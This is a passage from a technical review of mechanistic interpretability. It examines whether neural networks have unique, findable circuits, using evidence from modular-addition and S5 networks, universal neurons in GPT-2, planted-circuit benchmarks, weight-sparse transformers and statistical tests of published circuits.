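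The decomposition is also imperfect by its own standard. With only the needed pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original model did 12% of the way through its training. A 20-step search for damaging combinations of pieces found ones that changed the model's predictions moderately, and a 160-step search found ones that ruined them. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, which leaves the researcher to decide how much robustness is enough.

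The results for attention show how much a mechanism can change with the choice of units. One head in the model's second layer puts most of its attention on the preceding token, and a researcher using heads as units would report a "previous token head". The weight decomposition instead found a pair of pieces, one for queries and one for keys, that spans several heads. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed the attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Both descriptions give the same computation but assign it to different parts of the model, and ablating the single head would leave some of the mechanism in place.

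### Returning to neurons

The case for treating neurons as the unique units does not depend on a researcher's choice of criterion, because an MLP applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately. For example, a function that sets negative values to zero turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first re-express the activations as their sum and difference, we get (0, 2), which the function leaves unchanged, and converting back gives (1, −1). The layer therefore computes something different when the coordinates change. Paulo and Belrose note that in networks with this function, one can still reorder the neurons, or rescale them with matching changes to the weights, without altering the result. The residual stream has no comparable step that singles out its coordinates.

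Neurons are also quantities that the network itself computes, so a circuit made of them has no reconstruction error. Such a circuit can be small. Nikankin and colleagues needed only a small share of the neurons to account for arithmetic, and in 2026 Yavuz could change a model's answer using a dozen or fewer. A neuron that takes part in several unrelated features may still play a clear role within one task.

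But the architecture fixes the neurons before training begins, so an untrained network has them too. Their uniqueness is therefore no evidence that they correspond to anything the network has learned. Braun and colleagues would add that a mechanism can spread over many neurons in several layers. A list of those neurons would then be correct but wouldn't show what they do together.

Even if researchers agreed to use neurons as the units, they could still find more than one circuit for the same behaviour. Méloux and colleagues used neurons as the units in their tiny XOR networks and found many perfect circuits in a single network.

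## Whether different models learn the same mechanism

A researcher who cannot tell which mechanism a network has can train a second network from different random weights and compare the two. If both learn the same mechanism, it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run or a pattern that someone read into one set of weights.

The universality hypothesis predicts this kind of agreement. Olah and colleagues supported it with features found in several image models, including curve detectors in four different architectures. They also explained that matching neurons by their activity isn't enough, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector would respond to many of the same photographs even though they detect different things. Better evidence would be several layers of features that match across models and are connected by the same pattern of weights.

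Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish a strong and a weak form of the universality hypothesis. In the strong form, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. In the weak form, models follow common principles, but each implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, add that models can share their outputs, the steps of their algorithm, the information they represent, or individual parts that do the same job.

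Even if different models all learned the same mechanisms, a single model could still have more than one for the same behaviour. Every copy of the hand-built XOR network, for example, would contain the same two mechanisms. Findings can also agree across models because of the method used. If zero ablation exaggerates the importance of a constant signal in one model, it will probably do the same in another.

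### Adding numbers on a clock

Small networks trained on modular addition are the best-studied case. Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In 2023 Neel Nanda and others reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned addition modulo 113, and found that it used angles. With a modulus of 12, the procedure works like this:

1. Place each number on a circle, 30 degrees apart. The number 10 sits at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 sits at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1).
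2. Add the angles by multiplying coordinates, using cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*. The result is (0.87, 0.5), which is at 30 degrees.
3. Score every possible answer *c* by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. The answer 1 sits at 30 degrees and gets the highest possible score, which is 1.

The neighbouring answers, 0 and 2, both score 0.87, only slightly below the right answer's 1. A second circle, on which each step covers 150 degrees, widens the gap. The right answer scores 1 there too, but its neighbours score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives the right answer 2 and the next-highest answers 1. Each circle corresponds to a frequency, as in Fourier analysis, which splits a signal into waves. Nanda's networks used between three and eight frequencies.

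*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven earlier studies for the claim that networks trained on modular addition arrange the numbers in a circle. But there is more than one way to add numbers stored in a circle.

### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the procedure above the Clock. It has to multiply one input's coordinates by the other's, which a transformer can do with its attention heads. When they trained a transformer whose attention was fixed to weight the two numbers equally, it learned a different procedure, which they call the Pizza.

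The Pizza starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint of the two points. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15 degrees, half the angle of the right answer. For 0 and 1, which have the same sum, the midpoint also lies at 15 degrees but much further from the centre. For 6 and 7, it lies at 195 degrees, on the opposite side of the same line. Doubling any of these angles gives 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The MLP does the doubling, and the score for each answer *c* is then

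|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The Clock's score is the second factor alone.

The first factor is a weakness when *a* and *b* are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then the centre and the network can't use that circle to tell 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. It compensates by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. With only one circle left, the fixed-attention network was right 32.8% of the time.

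Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the two procedures apart. In the Pizza, both inputs enter through their average, so a small change to either has the same effect on the output, whereas in the Clock the effect of changing one input depends on the other. Zhong and colleagues also measured "distance irrelevance", which is near 0 if the score for the right answer depends mainly on how far apart the inputs are.

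| Measure | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Learned attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two inputs' effects on the output | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

With a single circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores. The Clock formula, which was wrong for this network, still explained 75%. A researcher who had tested only the Clock might have thought it fit reasonably well.

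The two networks used different procedures despite having the same task and data, which looked like a counterexample to universality. When Zhong and colleagues varied a network's width or the strength of its attention, it switched sharply from one procedure to the other. Some networks also ran several imperfect procedures in parallel, so the result also bears on whether a single model has only one mechanism for a behaviour.

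They ran the MLP on every possible input and checked that it doubles an angle, but they did not explain how it does so, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out. That paper's own explanation is that the neurons together approximate an integral by adding up many small pieces.

### Bringing the two under one description

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm. The algorithm is modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a sum modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on, so it must be 10, the only number in both lists.

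Each list is a coset, a set of numbers spaced evenly around the circle. A network working modulo a prime such as 59 has no exact cosets. But a neuron with a given frequency still responds to numbers that fall close together on its own circle, and McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and a few together leave only one.

They compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whichever data structures a programmer uses to write it. At that level, the dispute between Clock and Pizza was about description. A description as vague as "it outputs the right sum" would also cover both procedures, along with everything else that works. Theirs is specific enough for them to predict that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. They confirmed this in Clock networks,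 Pizza networks and MLPs, using both prime and composite moduli. The prediction could have failed, since in MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, the number of frequencies is about half the modulus.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a bolder claim, which is about the networks themselves. They say that the Clock does not arise in practice. They model a first-layer neuron of frequency *f* as computing

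cos(2π*fa*/*n* + φ) + cos(2π*fb*/*n* + ψ)

before its non-linear step, where *n* is the modulus. If φ = ψ for every neuron, the neurons of one frequency together record only the sum of the two points on the circle, which is the Pizza's midpoint doubled. Plotted for all pairs of inputs, these sums fill a disc. If φ and ψ are independent, the neurons record both points separately, and the plot is a torus (the surface of a ring). The Clock's circle cannot occur in either case.

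They then downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each type. In both, the neurons of one frequency formed a disc, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of their variation. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with fixed attention and those with learned attention had nearly the same distribution of phases.

That is good evidence that the two types of network pass similar information into the MLP. But two networks could start from the same disc and still process it differently, so this evidence does not by itself explain the differences in the table above, which are also facts about the networks.

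Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained MLPs that receive the two embeddings side by side, and these formed a torus. They count this as universality too, because the disc is a linear projection of the torus. The claim is weak for these MLPs because their first layer can only add up weighted inputs, so once the embeddings are circles, it can only produce a projection of the torus. The finding is more informative for transformers with learned attention, which could have multiplied the inputs but apparently did not.

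### The dispute over group multiplication

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each one. Another is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Three teams studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine elements of S₅, and gave three accounts of how the networks do it.

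Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks use representations in the mathematical sense, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their elements. The network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b* and multiplies them. For each candidate answer *c*, it then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes *c* and scores *c* by the trace of the final matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries.

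If each matrix records where a rearrangement sends every object, the trace counts the objects that end up where they started. Undoing the right answer returns all five objects to their places, while undoing a wrong answer returns at most three. For S₅, networks most often learn four-by-four matrices, whose trace is that count minus one. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, so the angle procedure is a special case.

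In the main network Chughtai and colleagues studied, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the 120 output scores, and removing the rest did not affect performance. They found signs of the same algorithm across seven groups, in both MLPs and transformers. But networks trained on S₅ with 50 different random seeds differed in which representations they used and how many. They concluded that the results support weak universality and count against strong universality.

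In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron sorts rearrangements into cosets, such as all those that move an object from place 1 to place 5. A neuron can test whether two rearrangements combined do this. The first moves the object in place 1 to some middle place, and the second moves an object from some middle place to place 5. The combination takes the object from 1 to 5 only if the two middle places are the same. The neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from one input, depending on the middle place, and −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from the other. The two numbers add up to zero exactly when the places match. Together, the 25 combinations of starting place and final place identify any rearrangement.

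Part of this disagreement was only about description. The number of cosets of this kind that a candidate shares with the true answer is the number of objects that both send to the same place, which is also what the trace counts. The networks' output scores therefore fit both accounts equally well. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this link between cosets and the trace.

The two papers also differ on what happens in the hidden layer. Chughtai and colleagues could recover the matrix for the combined element almost exactly from the hidden neurons, and removing it ruined the network's performance. Stander and colleagues found no sign that the layer multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case of one-by-one matrices that record whether a rearrangement is even or odd. Both findings can be correct, since a layer may contain the numbers in a matrix product without having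 computed them by multiplying matrices.

Stander and colleagues supported their account with interventions on 128 networks. Flipping the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while flipping both left it unchanged, as expected from the cancellation. Replacing the neurons' usual non-linear function with the absolute value lowered the networks' loss. They say the representation-based account does not predict this.

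*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that each neuron has both properties. The representation's matrices permute a small set of vectors. The most common representation of S₅ has five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and a rearrangement's matrix shuffles them in the same way as the rearrangement shuffles the objects. Each neuron handles one ordered pair of vectors, so a full circuit needs 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. This also explains why, in the first study, networks learned one of S₅'s two representations with four-by-four matrices much more often than the other. The smallest set of vectors for the less common one has ten members, so its circuit needs 100 neurons.

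#### Testing the accounts with proofs

Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by using each one to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Running the network on every input would establish its accuracy, but a correct account should allow a shortcut. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly, then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from it. If that difference is smaller than the right answer's lead in the idealised network, the real network must also give the right answer.

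Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks trained on S₅. Using their own account, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. They never got a bound above zero from the coset account. They concede that this is not strong evidence against the coset account, because a loose step in translating it into a proof could also have weakened the bound.

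Their results also weaken the evidence from the earlier interventions. They repeated some of those interventions on a network that they knew did not fit the coset account, and the effects were in the same direction. An intervention's results can therefore match an account's predictions without ruling out the alternatives.

Their own account also gave no guarantee for roughly half of the networks. When they inspected these networks, they found that many really were different. In some, a vector that should have been the same for every neuron in the circuit varied between neurons, and these networks had higher loss and larger weights. Others lacked neurons for some of the pairs. So even with identical data and architecture, some of the variation between seeds is in the networks themselves rather than in how people describe them.

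#### Predicting the result before training

All three accounts came from inspecting networks after training. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, instead calculated in advance where a network's embeddings would end up. They proved that the symmetry of the multiplication task allows only one family of subspaces, each made up of complete representations. The subspace must also distinguish all the elements. On S₅, the two smallest subspaces that meet both conditions each have 16 of the 120 dimensions.

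After ordinary training, the median network had 90.5% of its embedding in a subspace of this smallest size. These networks usually memorise their training examples long before they generalise to new ones, a delay known as grokking. When Jeong and colleagues confined networks to the predicted subspace from the start, the median network generalised after 150 steps instead of 64,050.

This is stronger evidence for universality than a match found afterwards, because nobody could have read the prediction into the trained weights. But a subspace shows what information a network keeps, not how the network uses it, so it is consistent with both the coset account and that of Wu and colleagues. The theory also ranks the two smallest candidates equally, which come from the two representations with four-by-four matrices. The difference between 25 and 100 neurons may explain why networks usually learn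 the same one.

### Neurons and heads that recur in language models

Researchers can't calculate in advance what a language model should learn, so they compare trained models part by part. Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds. They recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens and found the neuron in each of the other models that correlated with it most strongly. They subtracted the correlation they got after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer, and called a neuron universal if the remainder was above 0.5.

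Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in a medium-sized GPT-2 counted as universal, or just over 1%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4% in GPT-2 small. The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. For example, one was active when the previous token contained a comma, and another was active in medical texts. Universal neurons also tended to have large weights. Training penalised large weights, so this suggests that these neurons matter.

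Identical data and architecture should have given the highest rate of agreement, so 1% to 4% is evidence against strong universality for neurons. It is much weaker evidence that the models compute differently, because with superposition, two models could represent the same feature with different mixtures of neurons, and no single neuron would have a match.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through training. More than 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints, and ablating them significantly increased the model's loss. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that attention heads attending to the preceding token appeared at roughly the same point in training in every seed of Pythia-14M. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four seeds of a small model and found the same large-scale organisation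 in each, although one structure, the "spacing fin", developed differently in two of them.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared whole circuits for IOI and three other tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training. They used EAP-IG to look for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

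Tigges and colleagues found that Name Mover Heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training in models of different sizes, at about the time the models learned IOI. Individual heads sometimes stopped acting as Name Mover Heads later in training, but the model's performance did not fall. They conclude that the algorithm stays the same even when different heads carry it out. Larger models also needed larger circuits for IOI.

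The models agree only in the kinds of head they use, and even this agreement has limits. Heads that suppress repeated words have opposite effects in GPT-2 small and Pythia. In GPT-2 small, they lower the score of the right name. In Pythia, they help the model choose it, because both names already have high scores and the heads mainly lower the one that occurs twice. Tigges and colleagues also scored the Pythia heads by how well they matched types known from earlier work. They checked that these types matter in Pythia, but this approach would tend to miss a mechanism that only Pythia has. The Pythia models also learn from the same text in the same order, so their agreement doesn't show whether models trained on other data would agree.

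### Comparing features and whole representations

A shared dictionary of features lets researchers compare two models without matching neurons one by one. In 2024 Anthropic researchers introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models at once. Each feature has a single strength on a given input but a separate vector in each model. If a feature's vector is close to zero in one model, the feature seems to belong only to the other.

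In 2025 Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and others showed that the sparsity penalty used to train a shared dictionary can make a feature that both models have look exclusive to one. They mainly compared a model with a fine-tuned version of itself, which is much easier than comparing two models trained separately. A shared dictionary also has the weaknesses of an ordinary one, so a feature that appears in both models may still be an arbitrary choice of direction.

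Other researchers compare representations as a whole. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and others proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models improve they converge on the same representation of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. In one test, they took captioned pictures and found each picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, then measured how much the two sets overlapped. Better language models agreed more with vision models. But the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and others left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

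Fabian Gröger and others argued in 2026 that some measures of similarity rise just because networks get wider or deeper. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, although different models still tended to place the same items near each other.

Even if two models' representations converged completely, that would not show that the models share a mechanism. The Clock and the Pizza both start by placing numbers on a circle, so their embeddings would match perfectly. The proposed difference is in what the network does next.

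### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

All these comparisons require someone to decide first what to look for. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva check whether two models share an interpretation without first working out what it is.

They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This deals with the problem that one network can have many interpretations and one interpretation many networks, because it compares whole sets of networks. Nobody can list such a set in full, so their algorithm samples from it:

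1. Take two models and, for each, a circuit for the task.
2. Make a variant of each model by changing components outside its circuit. If the circuit is right, the variant still has the same interpretation.
3. Ask whether each model's internal activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Closeness means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other.
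4. Repeat *n* times and count the comparisons, *s*, in which the model's own variant was at least as close. The score, called congruity, is 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

Each round makes two comparisons, so ten rounds make 20. If the models have different interpretations, the variant should win all 20, and the score is 0. If the other model is just as good a match, the variant should win about 10, and the score is close to 1.

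Sun and Toneva also prove when similar activations imply similar interpretations. Let *D* be the distance between the interpretations and *r* the distance between the models' activations. Then, under certain assumptions,

(*r* − *e*) / (*L* + 1) ≤ *D* ≤ *r* + *κ*₁ + *κ*₂ + *e* + 2ω

*e* combines the difference between the models' outputs with the error from treating their activations as linearly related to those outputs. *L* limits how much a small change in the circuit can change the activations, and ω measures how much of the circuit the activations do not reveal. Each *κ* is the largest distance between two networks that implement the same interpretation.

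The left side means that very different activations rule out equivalent interpretations. The right side guarantees that models with similar activations have similar interpretations, but only if both *κ* are small. If each *κ* is 1, two models with identical activations could still have interpretations at a distance of 2. The guarantee is weakest for the vaguest interpretations, which have a large *κ* because they have many dissimilar implementations.

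They first tested congruity on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each algorithm. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The score seems to reflect how different two algorithms are, not only whether they differ.

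For IOI, they compared GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. This fits the earlier finding that Pythia models of different sizes use one algorithm and GPT-2 models a somewhat different one. There were unexplained exceptions, such as a raised score between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium. The families were also trained on different text, which could make their activations less alike even if they did IOI the same way. The six hand-written algorithms did not test for this.

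Another experiment compared how GPT-2 predicts different kinds of token with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was higher for full stops and other sentence-ending marks, which depend heavily on grammar, but not for articles and prepositions.

The method still needs a circuit, though it doesn't need a description of the algorithm. Sun and Toneva made their IOI variants by changing components that earlier studies had left out of the circuit. If one of those studies missed a component that the model uses, changing it could alter the mechanism, and the variant would then no longer implement the same interpretation. Congruity scores could also differ if two searches found different circuits for the same model.

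## Tests on networks whose mechanism is known

A realist about circuits claims that a network has a mechanism for a behaviour and that good methods will find it. Researchers can't test the second claim separately on GPT-2 small, because if two methods disagree, the model may have no single mechanism to find. They can rule out that possibility by building a known mechanism into a network. If methods disagree even about that network, their disagreement about GPT-2 small is weak evidence that the model has no true mechanism.

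Finding a mechanism that researchers built into a network does not show that ordinary training produces a single mechanism. The built network may also contain mechanisms that its builders did not intend.

### Compiled and planted circuits

Tracr, which David Lindner and others introduced in 2023, compiles programs written in the language RASP into the weights of a transformer. RASP's operations correspond to computations that attention heads and MLPs can perform. In the compiled transformer that Miller and colleagues tested, for example, an MLP marks each "x" with 1 and every other character with 0, and an attention head averages the marks. Compiled networks are easy to study but unrealistic, because most of their weights are zero and they have no superposition.

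Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained more realistic networks to follow known circuits, 85 of them compiled by Tracr and one a simplified IOI circuit. The training had three requirements:

1. Swapping a planted variable's value between two inputs must change the network's answer as it changes the program's.
2. Swapping the value of a component outside the circuit must leave the answer unchanged.
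3. Without any swap, the answer must be right.

An earlier method lacked the second requirement, and components outside the circuit ended up affecting the output.

The first requirement also excludes some duplicate mechanisms. The hand-built XOR network would fail this requirement if OR and AND were the planted variables. On the input (0, 1), setting OR and AND to the values they take on (0, 0) should change the answer to 0, but "*b* only" would keep the answer at 1.

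Even so, the planted circuits are not perfectly isolated, and they can fail an ordinary faithfulness test. In the 16 networks that Gupta and colleagues studied most closely, mean-ablating components outside the circuit one at a time had almost no effect. When they ablated all of these components together, accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. In the network that computes the share of "x", no answer stayed within 0.05 of the original.

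The outside components may have been compensating for one another, or ablating so many at once may have put the network into a state that never occurred in training. To discourage such compensation, the researchers later changed the second requirement so that training swapped about half of the outside components at once.

The planted circuit also assigns jobs only to whole heads and MLPs. A head can do its job through where it attends, what it copies, or both, so the mechanism inside each part can still be unknown even when the circuit is known.

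### How well the programs recover a planted circuit

Gupta and colleagues ran five discovery programs on the 16 networks and scored each program by how reliably it ranked planted edges above other edges. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no significant difference between them, and plain EAP did worst. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen EAP score about 91% of the time, and higher than one from subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep, 74% of the time. An earlier comparison that relied mostly on hand-found circuits had not found a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

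EAP's failure may be partly due to the benchmark. EAP relies on gradients, and these networks had unusually small ones, possibly because the researchers trained them until they met the requirements perfectly.

A program that ranks the planted edges highly may still return different circuits on different runs. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four programs 30 times each on ten of the later InterpBench networks. They gave every circuit the same number of edges as the planted one and measured how often the circuit matched the full network's answers when everything outside it was resampled. In the four networks below, EAP-IG returned 30 different circuits in 30 runs.

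| Planted task | Edges in the planted graph | Edges allowed | Match, EAP-IG circuits | Match, planted circuit with 20% of its edges replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide each number by the largest | 20 | 127 | 100% | 29% |
| Reverse the sequence | 14 | 177 | 100% | 52% |
| Swap neighbouring elements | 13 | 111 | 100% | 46% |
| Output the last element, then zeros | 14 | 112 | 99.8% | 92% |

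So a network with one planted mechanism can yield many different faithful circuits. The third column suggests that this is because the size limit was several times larger than the planted graph. Geng and colleagues needed a limit that large because running the planted circuit exactly meant keeping every outgoing edge of each planted component. In the first network, a program could find the same 20 important edges each time and fill the other 107 places differently, and counting distinct circuits cannot show whether this happened.

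The last column shows that replacing a fifth of the edges at random usually ruins the circuit, so the edges are not interchangeable. The last task is probably an exception because about 89% of its answers are zero, so a broken circuit that always outputs zero would be right that often.

The choice of ablation can also lead a researcher to reject the planted circuit. In the network that swaps neighbouring elements, Geng and colleagues compared the planted circuit with 180 randomly edited versions. Under zero ablation, 72% of the edited versions got a better faithfulness score, although those versions matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. Under resampling, only 1% got a better score. The comparison favours resampling, because the researchers also used it to measure how often the answers matched. But it shows that two ablations can rank the same circuits in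 opposite orders even in a network known to have a mechanism.

*CircuitKIT* (2026) reports tests of six programs on IOI in GPT-2 small, a network with no planted mechanism. EAP's circuit recovered 60% of the heads in the published circuit and scored 0.88 for faithfulness under zero ablation. Another program's circuit scored a perfect 1.00 but recovered none of those heads. That circuit could be a second mechanism, or the program could have assembled it from parts that normally do something else. The builder of a planted network could tell which.

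An explanation must also correctly describe what the parts compute. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) extends InterpBench with descriptions of what 163 components do, so that researchers can check an explanation of the computation as well as a list of parts. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy network that computes known logical functions, a cross-layer transcoder (the kind of replacement model used for attribution graphs) can turn a calculation with several successive steps into a sum of one-step calculations. The transcoder's outputs still match the network's, so only someone who knew the true steps would notice the error.

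### The objection that benchmarks assume one answer

Chen and colleagues object that these benchmarks measure success by closeness to a predefined circuit, and so assume that a single correct explanation exists. This is not very persuasive as a criticism of the networks themselves, because their builders either compiled the mechanism into the network or trained the network until its answers depended on the planted variables and not on the other components.

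The objection applies more strongly to the scoring, which penalises equally good alternatives just as grading against hand-found circuits does. A program that does well on networks with one mechanism could also fail on a network with two, because the benchmark does not reward finding the second.

Researchers could fix this by planting two mechanisms for the same inputs, as in the hand-built XOR network, and checking whether a program returns both. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a similar control experiment, but its two rules applied to different prompts.

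### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also let a network learn its own mechanism, rather than planting one, but constrain training so that the mechanism is simple enough to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

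They then wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they used gradient descent to learn which nodes to keep, penalising both errors and circuit size. They replaced each discarded node's value with its average over the training data. A node here is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream, so it is much smaller than a whole head. An edge is a single nonzero weight.

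The circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits that were equally accurate on the tasks but came from a dense model (one with mostly nonzero weights) that predicted code about as well overall. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

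Gao and colleagues tested whether each circuit was sufficient by mean-ablating everything else, and whether it was necessary by ablating only the circuit. Ablating the circuit severely damaged performance, which counts against a complete second mechanism elsewhere in the model. A model with a second mechanism would be expected to keep working, as the hand-built XOR network does when either pair of units is removed.

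Their best evidence comes from predicting the model's mistakes. In the circuit that determines whether the model closes one bracket or two, an attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If that is how the model counts, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it close too many. The full model made both mistakes on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

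#### Smaller, but not unique

The bracket circuit also shows that sparsity does not remove redundancy. A head in the second of two successive attention layers essentially repeated the first layer's work, and the two layers wrote nearly the same signal to one channel. The researchers deleted the second layer from their circuit by hand and strengthened the first to compensate. They checked that a rescaled copy of the first layer's signal could replace most of the second's, so the duplication was probably harmless, but the published circuit is still a simplified version of what the model does.

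*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication on small models trained on simple stories, mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits but found a more serious problem in one task. The model had to complete sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". The pruning prompts always named one male and one female character, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's.

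The full model was right 81% of the time when both characters had the same gender, so it could not have relied on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs from different random starts, 77 produced an accurate circuit, and many of those circuits failed on almost every same-gender prompt. The 77 circuits differ in what they compute as well as in their parts, and many are incorrect descriptions of the model.

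The replication also pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "when" after sentences about girls and "is" after sentences about boys. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun. Learning the nonsense rule would not have helped the model in training, so the search must have built that circuit.

These experiments used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation used in the original study. Mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits. The results are evidence against the pruning method rather than against sparse training. Sparsity clearly makes circuits smaller and easier to read, but the evidence that it makes them close to unique is poor.

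A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), explains weights one at a time instead of pruning for a task. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This makes it less likely that the interpretable structure comes from the pruning search. But one weight can be part of many circuits, so explaining it does not show which circuit produces a given behaviour.

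### Published circuits against random ones

It is hard to judge a published circuit's faithfulness without knowing what an arbitrary circuit would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, supplied comparisons for six circuits, two of them compiled by Tracr and four found by researchers in trained transformers. They began with three strict tests:

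- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the rest of the model's performance has no statistical relation to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge matters more than removing an edge from a randomly added path.

The compiled circuits behaved as expected of a true circuit. In small transformers, the circuit for induction (repeating what followed an earlier occurrence of a token) passed the tests for independence and minimality, while the circuit for completing Python documentation passed only the test for minimality. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, for IOI and for choosing a later year, passed none of the tests. The IOI circuit remained as faithful with about 20% of its edges removed, and the year circuit with about half removed.

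A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they find no significant departure from the ideal. Passing is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss a real departure.

The published circuits did much better against random circuits. The IOI and year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the other two beat random circuits containing 30%. Removing any of the four also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. So these circuits are not arbitrary, but they need not be unique. The two low-overlap IOI circuits of Chen and colleagues would probably beat random circuits too, because a search had selected both for accuracy.

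One of the comparisons does bear on uniqueness. If only one circuit can do the task, a random circuit should be as faithful as the published circuit only when it contains the published circuit. If a second circuit were equally good, random circuits would succeed more often. Shi and colleagues found that the probability of a random circuit being as faithful as the published one roughly matched the probability of it containing the published one, and the match was closer for induction than for Python documentation. But they drew only 100 random circuits at each size. A random circuit must also be very large to be likely to contain hundreds of particular edges, and a circuit that large may well contain most of any alternative too.

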